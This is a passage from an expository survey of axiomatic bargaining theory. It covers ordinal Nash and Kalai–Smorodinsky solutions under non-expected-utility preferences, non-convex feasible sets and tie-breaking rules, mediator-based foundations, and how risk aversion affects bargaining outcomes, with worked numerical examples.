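| X | Z, by the second | 37% | 29% | Yes |

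In the first row, the first stakeholder prefers p·X to the flip if p² > 0.4, which means p > 0.63. The second would keep the flip rather than accept X if 0.4p² ≥ 0.2, which means p ≥ 0.71. At a breakdown risk of one third, p is about 0.67, so the first stakeholder's demand is credible and the second gives in.

Z is the only agreement that survives every demand. If Z is unavailable, both X and Y survive, but no coin flip between them does, whether fair or biased. The product rule gave the same results on the original utility scale, but now they don't depend on that scale. An arbitrator could check each entry in the table by offering the stakeholders the relevant lotteries.

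If both parties share the same w, it cancels out of the comparison between two definite agreements. The first party's demand for x is credible when w(p) > u₁(y)/u₁(x), and the second party has an answer when w(p) ≥ u₂(x)/u₂(y). So y stands against x if and only if the product of the parties' utilities is at least as high at y as at x, as under expected utility. Shared pessimism changes the outcome only by making lotteries less attractive as agreements.

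### Axioms about preferences

Rubinstein and colleagues also restated Nash's axioms. They need no axiom about rescaling utilities, because their version of the problem has no utilities. Their efficiency axiom is the usual one. Symmetry applies when swapping the names of agreements in pairs would exchange the two parties' preferences. Swapping X and Y does this in the running example, so a rule that picks one agreement must pick one that the swap leaves unchanged, such as Z.

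The third axiom, which replaces contraction independence, keeps the set of agreements fixed and changes one party's attitude to risk. Suppose that y is the solution and one party becomes less willing to risk breakdown for anything better than y. Its ranking of definite agreements stays the same, and it would still run the same risks to defend y against anything worse. The axiom requires y to remain the solution, since that party now has fewer credible demands and its answers to the other party's demands have not changed.

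Under expected utility, the three axioms select the agreement with the highest product of utilities, by an argument close to Nash's own. It starts, as his does, by scaling utilities so that this agreement is worth 1 to each party and no agreement has utilities that add up to more than 2. It then compares the parties with two imaginary ones who rank the definite agreements in the same way but are bolder, so that the utilities of every efficient agreement add up to exactly 2. The imaginary parties' problem is symmetric, so the first two axioms select the agreement worth 1 to each. The real parties differ only in being more wary of demanding something better, so the third axiom selects the same agreement for them.

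De Clippel objects to two of these axioms. The third shares the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" with Nash's condition, but it compares people with different preferences, whereas Nash's condition compares different sets of agreements. The symmetry axiom assumes more than equal bargaining ability. It requires the solution to treat two parties alike whenever the set of utility pairs they can reach is symmetric. This brings back some of the reliance on utilities that the new definition was meant to remove.

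### Which preferences fit?

The 1992 results cover a family of preferences outside expected utility, but Grant and Kajii (1995), in *A cardinal characterization of the Rubinstein-Safra-Thomson axiomatic bargaining theory*, found the family too narrow. Its assumptions essentially exclude the rank-dependent and betweenness preferences that can explain paradoxes such as Allais's. They showed that the analysis can be modified to hold for a wider class, which includes some rank-dependent preferences. Preferences in this class have what they call a disagreement linear representation, a utility scale that is linear in probability along lotteries that end in disagreement.

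Such a scale exists if a party that is indifferent between two prospects stays indifferent when the same further risk of breakdown is added to both. That is, if x is as good as p·b, where b is the party's favourite agreement, then q·x is as good as (qp)·b for every q. Let v(x) be the chance of b, with D otherwise, that the party finds as good as x. Then p·x is as good as a chance p·v(x) of b, so its value on this scale is p·v(x). The proof for expected utility used only this property, so it also works with v in place of u, and the agreements that stand are those that maximise v₁·v₂.

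For a rank-dependent party, the property requires w(qp) = w(q)·w(p). If the set of agreements is rich enough, only power weighting functions, w(p) = pᵃ, satisfy this. The running example uses such a function, with v(x) = √u(x). On this scale, the product is 0.45 for both X and Y, 0.40 for the flip, and 0.50 for Z.

The values of v are the answers to Nash's question, so an arbitrator can multiply the parties' answers without knowing w. But the arbitrator also has to ask about the coin flip, rather than average the answers for X and Y. Each stakeholder answers 100 per cent for one of these and 45 per cent for the other. Averaging them, as expected utility would allow, values the flip at 72 per cent and gives it a product of 0.52, so the arbitrator would choose it over Z. The stakeholders' actual answer for the flip is 63 per cent, and both prefer Z. *The ordinal Nash social welfare function*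 (Hanany, 2008) ranks social states by comparing such probabilities, with a common worst state in place of D.

Parties with a power weighting function can make the Allais choices. Suppose w(p) = p^1.3 and utility equals money. In the first pair, the risky lottery is worth about 2,393, so they choose the sure 2,400. In the second, they choose the 33 per cent chance of 2,500, which is worth 592, over the 34 per cent chance of 2,400, which is worth 590. But they can't reverse their choice between 3,000 for sure and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000 when both probabilities are divided by four, as people commonly do. If getting nothing is the disagreement outcome, dividing the probabilities only adds a risk of breakdown, which by assumption leaves their ranking unchanged.

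### Splitting a dollar

Houba and colleagues wanted a formula that applied economists could use as easily as Nash's product. They considered two parties who divide a dollar and get nothing if they disagree. The first party's share is s. Each party has its own utility function u and probability weighting function w, and values a chance p of receiving a share at w(p) times the share's utility.

Suppose that the first party demands a slightly larger share, s + ε. This raises its utility by a fraction of about ε·u₁′(s)/u₁(s), where the prime marks the slope of the function. A small risk r of breakdown lowers the value of an agreement by a fraction of about r·w₁′(1), because w₁′(1) is the slope of the weighting function at certainty. The highest risk that the first party would run for the extra share is therefore about

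ε·u₁′(s) / [u₁(s)·w₁′(1)].

The second party stands to lose ε, and by the same reasoning would run a risk of up to about

ε·u₂′(1 − s) / [u₂(1 − s)·w₂′(1)]

to prevent the change. For the division to stand, the first amount must not exceed the second. When the second party demands ε more, the roles are reversed, and the second amount must not exceed the first. So the two must be equal, which gives

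w₂′(1)·u₁′(s)/u₁(s) = w₁′(1)·u₂′(1 − s)/u₂(1 − s).

This is the condition for a maximum of w₂′(1)·ln u₁(s) + w₁′(1)·ln u₂(1 − s). Houba and colleagues assume that the logarithm of each utility function is concave, so only one division meets the condition. If a division is the ordinal Nash solution, it therefore maximises

u₁(s)^w₂′(1) · u₂(1 − s)^w₁′(1).

In the Nash product, each party's utility is raised to the power of the slope of the other party's weighting function at certainty, so a party whose own function is steep there gets less. The rest of the function doesn't matter because nobody would run a large risk for a tiny gain. Burgos, Grant and Kajii (2002), in *Bargaining and boldness*, call a party's willingness to risk disagreement for a marginal improvement its marginal boldness. They found that with smooth preferences, the parties are equally marginally bold at every ordinal Nash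 solution.

In Gul's model, w′(1) = 1 + β. If both parties have linear utility, with β = 1 for the first and β = 0 for the second, the first party's share s maximises s·(1 − s)², which gives that party one third of the dollar. An equal split fails because the first party would give in if the second demanded one more cent. The second party would accept a risk of just under 2 per cent to get 51 cents instead of 50, but the first would accept a risk of only about 1 per cent to keep 50 cents instead of 49.

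The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also has a version without utilities, which Rubinstein and colleagues proposed. It is the efficient agreement that each party finds as good as the same chance p of its own favourite, with D otherwise. For the dollar, the conditions are w₁(p) = s and p = 1 − s. With β = 1 the weighting function is w₁(p) = p/(2 − p), so

(1 − s)/(1 + s) = s, or s² + 2s − 1 = 0.

The first party gets √2 − 1, or about 0.414, of the dollar, and each party finds its share as good as a 59 per cent chance of the whole dollar. The original rule, which equalises the fractions of utility, would instead give an equal split. Volij and Winter's version of Nash's theory, which keeps the product but applies it to Yaari's utilities, would also give an equal split whenever both parties are risk-averse.

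The table varies the first party's weighting function. Utility is linear for both, and the second party maximises expected utility.

| First party's attitude to risk | Slope at certainty | Share, ordinal Nash | Share, Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gul, β = 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| w(p) = p² | 2 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| w(p) = 1 − √(1 − p) | No limit | No solution | 0.38 |
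| Tversky and Kahneman's weights | No limit | No solution | 0.45 |

The second and third attitudes give the same Nash share although they differ at every probability between 0 and 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky share depends on the weight of one intermediate probability, so it differs between the two attitudes.

### When no agreement survives

The last two rows of the table have no ordinal Nash solution. If the first party weights probabilities by w(p) = 1 − √(1 − p), a 1 per cent risk of breakdown lowers the value of an agreement to that party by 10 per cent. At an equal split, the second party can credibly demand 51 cents at that risk, since 0.99 × 51 is more than 50. The first party accepts 49 cents, because insisting on 50 at the same risk is worth 45 to that party.

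The same thing happens at any positive share, because the risk the first party will tolerate shrinks faster than the amount in dispute. For example, if the first party has only 10 cents, the second can credibly demand a tenth of a cent more at a 0.1 per cent risk of breakdown, and the first gives in again. A division that leaves the first party with nothing does not stand either. The first party can then credibly demand half the dollar at any risk of breakdown below 100 per cent, and at a 90 per cent risk the second party would rather accept half than insist on everything. The function that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to choices about gains gives the same result because it also becomes infinitely steep at certainty. If both parties have identical weights, however steep, the weights cancel and the equal split stands.

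Houba and colleagues assume finite slopes, but this does not guarantee a solution. They derived their formula from small demands, so it is only a necessary condition, and a large demand may still succeed. Suppose that both weighting functions have a slope of 1 at certainty, so that the formula selects an equal split, and that the first party gives a 68 per cent chance a weight of only 0.4. The second party then demands 75 cents at a breakdown risk of 32 per cent. The demand is credible because 0.68 × 75 = 51, which is more than the 50 cents from an equal split. The first party values insisting on 50 cents at 0.4 × 50 = 20, and so accepts 25. The equal split therefore fails, and no other division satisfies the formula, so there is no solution. Houba and colleagues rely on the 1992 paper for existence and uniqueness, but its assumptions do not hold for weighting functions in general.

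Hanany and Safra (2000), in *Existence and uniqueness of ordinal Nash outcomes*, used what they call induced utilities to derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a solution to exist and for it to be unique. Hanany (2007), in *Appeals immune bargaining solution with variable alternative sets*, let the set of agreements vary and stated conditions on pairs of preferences under which the solution is well defined and is the only one that satisfies a set of axioms. De Clippel points out that the 2007 theory allows only definite agreements, and that both parties may prefer a lottery to the agreement the theory selects.

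These results suggest using the formula to find a candidate and then checking that candidate against large demands. The check is easy for the dollar with β = 1. The second party can answer every demand by the first for a share s above one third if (3s − 1)² ≥ 0, which always holds. The second party's demands lead to the same inequality.

### Goods and lotteries instead of utilities

De Clippel keeps expected utility but states Nash's axioms in terms of goods and people instead of utility scales. An outcome gives each party a bundle of goods, the parties can agree on any lottery over the available outcomes, and each cares only about its own bundle. Symmetry, for example, becomes anonymity, which requires that if the parties swap roles, they also swap bundles. Contraction independence concerns the removal of actual outcomes.

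Nash's conditions, adapted in this way, do not single out his solution. When there is one good, another rule also satisfies them. For each lottery, it finds the sure amount that each party considers equally good, then it chooses the lottery for which the smaller of the two amounts is largest. This rule relies on sure amounts that may not be available in the problem, so de Clippel's axiom about tastes for unavailable outcomes excludes it. Together with the adapted conditions and a requirement that both parties do better than D, that axiom leaves only the Nash solution. Utilities that are linear in probability then follow from the axioms instead of being part of the description. The corresponding result for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution holds only when the parties bargain over more than one good.

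The proof depends on a simple problem in which one party wins a prize and the other gets nothing. The axioms require a fair coin to decide who wins, whatever each party's prize is. De Clippel discusses an objection by the economist John Roemer, in which one person can win a silver dollar and the other a Rolls-Royce. Roemer expected them to agree on a much higher chance of winning for the person whose prize is the silver dollar. Anyone who shares this expectation but accepts the other axioms has to give up contraction independence.

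The published version, *On the redundancy of the implicit welfarist axiom in bargaining theory* (de Clippel, 2015), extended the result for the Nash solution to a larger class of preferences, including some that depart from expected utility.

### When the agreement is itself a lottery

When parties can agree on lotteries, the ordinal definition also requires them to have preferences over lotteries whose prizes are themselves lotteries. Suppose y is the fair coin flip for the two prizes. Then p·y means that the talks survive with probability p, and the coin is flipped only if they do. Rank-dependent utility and Gul's model, as stated so far, value lotteries with a single draw, so they need a further rule for draws in sequence.

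One possible rule is to multiply the probabilities and value the resulting single lottery, so that each party cares only about its total chance of winning its prize. Suppose the current proposal is a fair coin, and the second party demands a 55 per cent chance at a breakdown risk of 8 per cent. The demand is credible because it gives the second party a 50.6 per cent chance (0.92 × 0.55), compared with 50 per cent from the fair coin. But the first party can answer it, because insisting on the fair coin gives it a 46 per cent chance, compared with 45 per cent if it gives in. The fair coin is the only lottery that survives every such demand, whatever the parties' weighting functions, as long as each prefers a higher chance of its prize to a lower one.

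Another rule is to work stage by stage, first finding the sure equivalent of the coin flip and then valuing a chance p of getting it. Let the first party have β = 1 and the second maximise expected utility. The first party then values insisting on the fair coin at w(0.92)·w(0.5) = 0.85 × 0.33, or about 0.284 of the value of the prize. It gives in, because a 45 per cent chance without any risk of breakdown is worth 0.290. The lottery that survives gives the first party a 38 per cent chance and the second 62 per cent.

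These two parties rank single-draw lotteries the same way under both rules, yet the first party's chance of the prize falls from 50 to 38 per cent. An arbitrator who wants to apply the definition therefore has to ask directly about sequences of draws. For example, the arbitrator could ask whether a party prefers a 45 per cent chance of the prize to a 92 per cent chance of getting to toss a fair coin for it.

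The rules agree if w(pq) = w(p)·w(q), which again requires a power function. The results for X, Y, Z and the coin flip above assume w(p) = p², so they hold under both rules. The same property matters in bargaining by alternating offers. Houba and colleagues found that the risk of breakdown in successive rounds makes most weighted preferences change from one round to the next. However, Volij (2002), in *A Remark on Bargaining and Non-Expected Utility*, showed that dynamically consistent players behave just like expected-utility maximisers in this kind of bargaining.

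## What can be chosen when the set of agreements has gaps?

Without the compromise Z, the boundary of the feasible set for two stakeholders with w(p) = p² curves inward towards D between X and Y. Nash's four conditions cannot all hold on sets like this one.

Without lotteries, the parties can choose only between the two policies, X and Y. Most work on non-convex sets assumes free disposal, meaning that parties can always throw utility away, which makes (0.2, 0.2) feasible too. This is the best pair with equal utilities, so symmetry selects it, but X gives the first stakeholder more without giving the second less. Symmetry therefore conflicts with efficiency, as *Rational Bargaining* (2026) notes for non-convex sets in general.

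Lotteries remove this conflict, because the fair coin gives (0.4, 0.4), which is both equal and efficient. But the other two conditions now lead to a contradiction. Contraction independence requires the flip to remain the choice when the only alternative is (0.8, 0.2), which is X with some of the first stakeholder's utility thrown away. If we double the second stakeholder's utilities, the flip becomes (0.4, 0.8) and the alternative becomes (0.8, 0.4). The flip should still be chosen, since only the units have changed, but the two options are now mirror images and symmetry rules out an unequal choice. Any rule that always selects a single agreement must therefore violate one of the four conditions.

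### Returning every maximiser

Kaneko (1980), in *An extension of the Nash bargaining problem and the Nash social welfare*, dropped the requirement that a solution be a single agreement. His solution is the set of all agreements with the highest Nash product. Xu and Yoshihara (2020), in *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, explain that this separates two ideas that Nash's symmetry condition had combined. Anonymity requires that if an agreement is chosen from a symmetric set, its mirror image is chosen too. Equity requires that the chosen agreement give both parties the same utility. Anonymity implies equity when a rule must choose one agreement, but not when it can choose several.

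Nash's conditions are consistent again when anonymity replaces equity, and Xu and Yoshihara proved that only Kaneko's solution satisfies them. Contraction independence now requires that if options are removed but some of the chosen agreements remain, the new choice consists of exactly those remaining agreements.

The proof shows why the rule chooses X over the flip. If the first stakeholder's utility from the flip rises to 0.5, the improved flip, (0.5, 0.4), has the same product of utilities as X. Multiplying the second stakeholder's utilities by 2.5 turns these options into (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5), which are mirror images, so the rule must return both. Without the improvement, only X remains of the two chosen agreements, so the rule chooses X alone over the original flip. The same argument works for Y, and the solution for the whole curve is X and Y, which both have a product of 0.2.

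*Extending the Nash solution to choice problems with reference points* (Sudhölter and Zarzuelo, 2013) defines a broader solution for sets with smooth frontiers. It contains every efficient point at which the Nash product is stationary, even if the product is not highest there. Between X and Y, the only such point is the fair coin, where the product is lowest. So stationarity, which identifies the Nash solution on a convex set, can select the mixture with the lowest product when the frontier sags inward.

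### Who breaks the tie?

An arbitrator who applies the product rule can carry out only one of X and Y, and tossing a coin to choose between them would impose the mixture that the rule ranks last. This can't happen under expected utility. A coin toss between two different agreements with the same positive product then always has a higher product than either, so the two could not have tied for first place.

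Tossing the coin can also leave both stakeholders worse off than necessary. Suppose a weak compromise gives each of them 0.44 for certain. The product of the two values is about 0.194, so the rule still returns X and Y, but both stakeholders would prefer the compromise to a coin toss between X and Y.

The alternative is to break ties by a fixed rule. Zhou (1997), in *The Nash Bargaining Theory with Non-Convex Problems*, kept the single answer, dropped symmetry, and required invariance to the units of utility only for convex problems. If the rule also satisfies contraction independence and gives both parties a gain, it must still choose a maximiser of a weighted product, u₁ᵃ·u₂ᵇ. In the running example, it chooses X if a is larger than b, and Y if b is larger. Equal weights leave the tie in place, and no weights select the flip.

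Xu and Yoshihara report a sharper result for two parties, by Qin, Tan and Wong. Only two rules meet all of these conditions: the rule always selects one agreement, gives both parties a gain, does not depend on the units of utility, satisfies contraction independence, and divides utility equally when the parties can share one unit of it in any way they like. One rule breaks every tie in the first party's favour, and the other in the second's. Qin, Tan and Wong (2023), in *On Iterated Nash Bargaining Solutions*, generalise this by maximising one weighted product after another, using each new set of weights to choose among the agreements still tied.

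Xu and Yoshihara also propose a fairer tie-break, the equitable Nash solution. Among the agreements with the highest product, it selects those in which the worse-off party gets the largest fraction of its best possible utility. For example, the agreements (3, 12), (6, 6) and (9, 4) all have a product of 36. The parties' best possible utilities are 9 and 12, so the smaller fraction is one half in (6, 6) and one third in the other two, and the tie-break selects (6, 6). It can't choose between X and Y, where the smaller fraction is 0.2 in both. Since the two policies are mirror images, any rule that treats the stakeholders alike must return both or neither.

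Exact ties are presumably rare, but near ties cause a similar problem. If the second stakeholder's utility from X is 0.21 instead of 0.20, the product rule selects X alone. If it is 0.19, the rule selects Y. An error of 0.01 in measuring one person's utility can decide whether the other gets 1 or 0.2. Ok and Zhou, in *Revealed Group Preferences on Non-Convex Choice Problems*, proved that this problem cannot be fully solved. A rule that always names one agreement and never jumps in response to small changes in the feasible set must sometimes pass up a gain for one party that would leave the other no worse off.

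### Rules that select the coin flip

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution avoids jumps if efficiency only rules out agreements that both parties could improve on. Conley and Wilkie (1991), in *The bargaining problem without convexity*, showed that under this condition the solution's original axioms still single it out on any set with free disposal. Köbberling and Peters could therefore use it for rank-dependent bargainers. In the running example, it still selects the fair coin, at (0.4, 0.4).

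Conley and Wilkie (1996), in *An Extension of the Nash Bargaining Solution to Nonconvex Problems*, offer another rule that always gives one answer, the Nash extension. The rule first fills in the gaps by adding every point on a straight line between feasible points, which gives the convex hull. It then draws a line from D to the Nash solution of the hull and selects the last feasible point on that line. In the running example, the Nash solution of the hull is (0.6, 0.6), and the line towards it leaves the feasible set at (0.4, 0.4), so this rule also selects the flip.

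Instead of contraction independence, the Nash extension satisfies a condition that Conley and Wilkie call ethical monotonicity. It requires that neither party gain when some options disappear but the hull of the remaining options still contains the old benchmark, here (0.6, 0.6). The Nash extension is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with symmetry, continuity, invariance to units and the weaker form of efficiency.

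The table compares the three rules. In its last column, X is worth 0.5 to the second stakeholder instead of 0.2.

| Rule | X and Y, no lotteries | With lotteries | With lotteries and a better X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Nash product | X and Y tied | X and Y tied | X |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (0.2, 0.2) | Fair coin | 2/3 chance of X |
| Nash extension | (0.2, 0.2) | Fair coin | 7/8 chance of X |

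When there is nothing between the policies, the two single-valued rules throw away most of what either policy offers, as the first column shows. Xu and Yoshihara give a starker example with three agreements, (1, 36), (2, 18) and (36, 1). The Nash extension and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution both give (2, 2), which the parties can reach only by taking the middle agreement and discarding 16 of the second party's 18 units.

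The benchmark is also hard to justify for pessimists. In a 1989 working paper, *The Bargaining Problem Without Convexity*, Conley and Wilkie argue that lotteries are real opportunities for people who maximise expected utility, and so should influence a settlement. But they reject lotteries as settlements, because people ultimately receive outcomes and a loser may refuse to comply unless a contract is binding. Neither part of this reasoning fits the running example, where no lottery is worth 0.6 to both stakeholders and the settlement the rule selects is itself a lottery. The benchmark would make sense if the system could alternate between X and Y and the stakeholders averaged their utilities over time, but then they could agree on alternation directly.

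### Weakening contraction independence

The contradiction at the start of this section relied on removing options until the parties' best hopes were no longer equal. With only (0.4, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.2) left, the first party could hope for 0.8 and the second for 0.4. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, argues that such a removal can change the parties' bargaining power, so the choice should be allowed to change too. His weaker axiom applies only when the parties' best hopes are equal both before and after the removal.

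This axiom, together with anonymity, continuity, invariance to units and a form of efficiency, allows a family of rules. Each rule first expresses every party's utility as a fraction of the most that party could get. In a simple subfamily, the arbitrator then considers a range of weights, symmetric around one half, and scores an agreement by its lowest weighted product over that range. The rule is the Nash solution if the range contains only equal weights. When the range contains all weights, the lowest product is the smaller of the two fractions, which gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Nakamura's full family also lets the arbitrator trust some weights more than others and calculate several scores, keeping the highest.

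For the two policies, we can calculate where the choice changes. X gives fractions of 1 and 0.2, so its score is lowest when the second stakeholder has the largest weight in the range, m, and equals 0.2ᵐ. The flip scores 0.4 at any weights. It beats both policies when

0.2ᵐ < 0.4, or m > ln 0.4 / ln 0.2 ≈ 0.57.

An arbitrator who considers weights from 0.45 to 0.55 still faces the tie, while one who considers weights from 0.4 to 0.6 selects the coin flip. The axioms do not determine how wide the range should be, and a modest difference in aversion to inequality can change the outcome.

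Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, weaken a different part of contraction independence. Suppose a rule returns both a and b because it cannot compare them. Then c becomes available, which is better than a but not comparable with b. Returning b and c seems reasonable, but the set-valued axiom forbids it, because if b is still chosen, a must be too. Nakada and Nakamura replace this axiom with ones that allow b and c to be chosen. The resulting solutions remove an agreement only if some alternative is a clear enough improvement, judged by differences in the logarithms of the parties' utilities.

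One such solution removes an agreement only if a single alternative has a higher weighted product at every weight in a given range. With weights from 0.45 to 0.55, X beats the fair coin at every weight, and only the two policies remain. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, neither policy beats the fair coin at every weight, so X, Y, the fair coin and some slightly biased coins all remain. Nakamura's rule gave a single choice for the same range. Coarse solutions suit an arbitrator who wants a shortlist, but they leave more ties to break.

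### Maximising the chance that both accept

All these rules start from the parties' utilities, including those of any available lotteries. *The Probability to Reach an Agreement as a Foundation for Axiomatic Bargaining* (Bastianello and LiCalzi, 2019) starts instead from a mediator who can make one proposal but cannot impose it. Each party accepts if the proposal is at least as good as its private threshold. The mediator knows how the parties rank the possible agreements but not their thresholds, so the mediator estimates the probability that each would accept. A party is certain to reject D and to accept its favourite among the efficient agreements that leave nobody worse off than D.

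The mediator wants both parties to accept. If the parties' acceptance thresholds are independent, the probability that both accept is the product of their acceptance probabilities. The Nash product is then the probability of agreement, and an arbitrator can explain a recommendation as the proposal most likely to succeed. The feasible set need not be convex, and the parties need not rank lotteries at all. The theory still uses the independence axiom, but applies it to the mediator's ranking of pairs of acceptance probabilities. This is a much weaker assumption, because the mediator cares only about whether the talks succeed.

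Suppose the mediator thinks that each stakeholder would accept the other's policy with probability 0.2. Proposing either X or Y succeeds with probability 0.2, so the two policies tie again. This time, drawing lots does no harm by the mediator's own standard. If the mediator privately tosses a coin and proposes the winner, the stakeholders respond to a definite policy and the chance of success is still 0.2. Bastianello and LiCalzi mention random selection as a way to settle such ties. A stakeholder who knew about the toss beforehand might still dislike it, but the theory does not account for this.

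Proposing the coin flip itself requires both stakeholders to accept a lottery. If each independently accepts with probability r, the flip is the better proposal when r² > 0.2, or when r is above about 0.45. A mediator can estimate r without knowing anyone's weighting function, although pessimism should lower r.

The mediator also needs to know how the two acceptances are related. If the stakeholders tend to be agreeable on the same occasions, to the greatest possible extent, both accept the flip with probability r, and it is the better proposal when r > 0.2. If one tends to be stubborn exactly when the other is agreeable, the probability that both accept can be as low as 2r − 1, so the flip is the better proposal whatever the relation only when r > 0.6. Bastianello and LiCalzi show that these extremes lead to two other familiar rules: maximal positive dependence gives the egalitarian rule,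 applied to acceptance probabilities, and maximal negative dependence gives the rule that maximises the sum of those probabilities.

Ignoring dependence between the parties' acceptance thresholds can lead a mediator to the wrong proposal. In an example from Bastianello and LiCalzi, two people divide a cake, and the mediator knows that the first person's threshold is at least as high as the second's but considers all such pairs equally likely. If the mediator multiplies the separate acceptance probabilities and maximises the product, the first person is offered about 71 per cent of the cake, whereas the proposal most likely to succeed gives that person two thirds.

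The mediator can estimate the acceptance probabilities by comparing each proposal with a random draw. Suppose the draw offers a party its favourite with probability 0.2 and D otherwise. If the mediator thinks the party is as likely to accept X as to accept the result of the draw, the estimate for X is 0.2. This resembles Nash's question to the parties, but it measures the mediator's beliefs instead of a party's taste for risk. The estimates can draw on precedent, social norms and the parties' claims. They can also reflect the size of the stakes, whereas raising a risk-neutral party's prize from 1 euro to 1,000 makes no difference in Nash's theory.

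Choosing the proposal most likely to succeed favours people who are hard to please. Bastianello and LiCalzi found that, when thresholds are independent, a party does better if the mediator believes the other party is more accommodating. A stakeholder may therefore gain by appearing stubborn. The method also always satisfies contraction independence, so it can reproduce the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution only in special cases.

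## Does a dislike of risk help or hurt a bargainer?

A mediator who wants both sides to accept gives more to the party that seems harder to please, which in Nash's theory is the party that minds risk less. Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that when two expected-utility maximisers bargain over riskless outcomes, each does better if the other becomes more risk-averse. The result holds for both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, and Volij and Winter count it among the most often quoted results in the bargaining literature.

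In the tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country, for example, both solutions would have set the tariff t at 1/2 if the country's utility had been t. With the concave utility √t, the country got only 1/3 under one solution and 0.38 under the other.

To see why, suppose that a party with utility u becomes more risk-averse. Its new utility is k(u), where k is increasing and concave, and we can set k(0) = 0 and k(1) = 1 without changing its preferences. What counts for the Nash solution is u′(s)/u(s), roughly the highest risk of breakdown that a party with share s would run per unit of extra share. The new ratio is

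k′(u)·u′(s)/k(u) ≤ u′(s)/u(s),

because a concave function that starts at 0 satisfies k(u) ≥ u·k′(u). At an equal split of a dollar, a party with linear utility would run a risk of about 2 per cent for one more cent, while a party with utility √s would run a risk of about 1 per cent. For the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the relevant fact is that k(u) is at least u. Every division now gives the more risk-averse party a larger fraction of its best possible utility, so equalising the fractions moves the agreement against it.

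### Which risks matter?

One person can be more cautious than another about almost every gamble and still be the tougher bargainer. In *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, Rausser and Simon (2016) showed that the 1981 result depends on comparing the parties over all risks, including those that involve the worst outcomes.

Suppose that a bargainer with utility √x divides a dollar with someone whose utility is linear. The bargainer gets 33 per cent under the Nash solution and 38 per cent under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Now suppose that the bargainer's utility is instead √x − 0.1 for shares above 4 per cent and 2.5x for smaller shares. The two functions differ by a constant above 4 per cent, so the bargainer ranks all gambles among those shares in the same way with either one. But moving from nothing to a 4 per cent share now adds only 0.1 to utility instead of 0.2, so the bargainer has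 less to lose from breakdown. The bargainer's share rises to 37 per cent under the Nash solution and 40 per cent under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If the new function curved slightly more above 4 per cent, the bargainer would be more averse to every gamble among those shares than with utility √x, and would still get more than a third under the Nash solution.

Rausser and Simon proved that a party can be more risk averse than another over all but an arbitrarily small range of outcomes and still be the tougher bargainer against every opponent. But a party is a weaker Nash bargainer if it is more averse to risks among outcomes no better than its current share. An arbitrator therefore learns little about bargaining strength from how people invest their savings, unless those investments risk outcomes about as bad as failing to agree.

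Loss aversion, the tendency to give extra weight to outcomes below a reference point, affects the bargain only when it changes how a party's loss from conceding compares with its loss from breakdown. In a model by Jonathan Shalev, each party's reference point is its own share under the solution. *Risk aversion for losses and the Nash bargaining solution* (Peters, 2021) reports Shalev's finding that loss aversion then leaves the Nash solution unchanged. For example, if the first party counts losses double at an equal split of a dollar, it loses two units by conceding one cent and a hundred if bargaining breaks down. The first loss is still one fiftieth of the second, as it would be without loss aversion.

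Shalev's result requires all losses to count extra at the same rate. Peters allows people to dread some losses more than others, and gives an example with one unit of money to divide. The first person values shares of at least a quarter at face value, and a smaller share x at 5x − 1, so getting nothing is worth −1. This person's share under the Nash solution falls from a half to a quarter. Breakdown is now so bad for them that they concede until they reach a quarter, below which the value of their share falls five times as fast. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same person a third.

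Peters also found that both solutions stay the same if the parties' losses from breakdown, measured from the agreement, grow in the same proportion, so the agreement shifts only when one party's losses grow proportionally more than the other's.

### When the agreement is a gamble

The 1981 result concerns agreements without risk. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, found that risk aversion can instead help a bargainer when an agreement may leave them worse off than no agreement would, because they then need better terms before they will sign.

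Suppose that two people bargain over the chance p that the first wins a large prize of $16. The second wins such a prize with probability 1 − p, and whoever doesn't win gets a small prize of $4. If they fail to agree, each gets $5. Let d be the chance of $16, with $4 otherwise, that a person finds as good as $5 for sure. A risk-neutral person answers 1/12, or about 8 per cent, and a more risk-averse person gives a higher answer. With utilities of 1 for $16 and 0 for $4, the Nash product is

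(p − d₁)(1 − p − d₂), which is highest at p = (1 + d₁ − d₂)/2.

If the first person answers 30 per cent and the second is risk-neutral, the first gets a 61 per cent chance of the large prize, so in this case the first person's dislike of risk helps them.

Now exchange the two smaller amounts, so that the small prize is $5 and each gets $4 if they fail to agree. No agreement can now turn out worse than disagreement. The Nash solution becomes

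p = ½[1 + d₂/(1 − d₂) − d₁/(1 − d₁)],

which gives the same first person only a 33 per cent chance. If the small prize equals the disagreement payment, both people's utilities depend only on their chances of winning, and each gets 50 per cent whatever their attitude to risk. Roth and Rothblum characterise when risk aversion is an advantage, a disadvantage or irrelevant for every game in which the disagreement outcome is certain.

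Exposure to risk can also help a party whose attitude to risk does not change. *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* describes Lucy White's result that when one side gets a fixed payment and the other, the residual claimant, gets whatever is left, a risk-averse claimant may prefer to bargain over a risky amount. The result applies to people who become more willing to take a given gamble as they get richer. Risk raises the average value they place on an extra unit of money, because bad luck would leave them with little. This makes them more willing to hold out for a better agreement.

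The effect also appears in the Nash solution. If the claimant has utility √x, the other side has linear utility and the amount is 100 for certain, the claimant gets 33. If the amount is instead equally likely to be 70 or 130, the other side gets a fixed 58 and the claimant bears all the risk, getting 12 or 72. The claimant finds this gamble as good as about 35 for certain, which is more than the 33 it gets when the amount is fixed.

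### Separating utility from weighting

Outside expected utility, the 1981 result fails even for some problems it was meant to cover. Safra and Zilcha (1993, reported by Volij and Winter) gave an example in which a party is worse off because its opponent has become more risk-averse. They found that, across a wide family of preferences, risk aversion can either help or hurt a bargainer.

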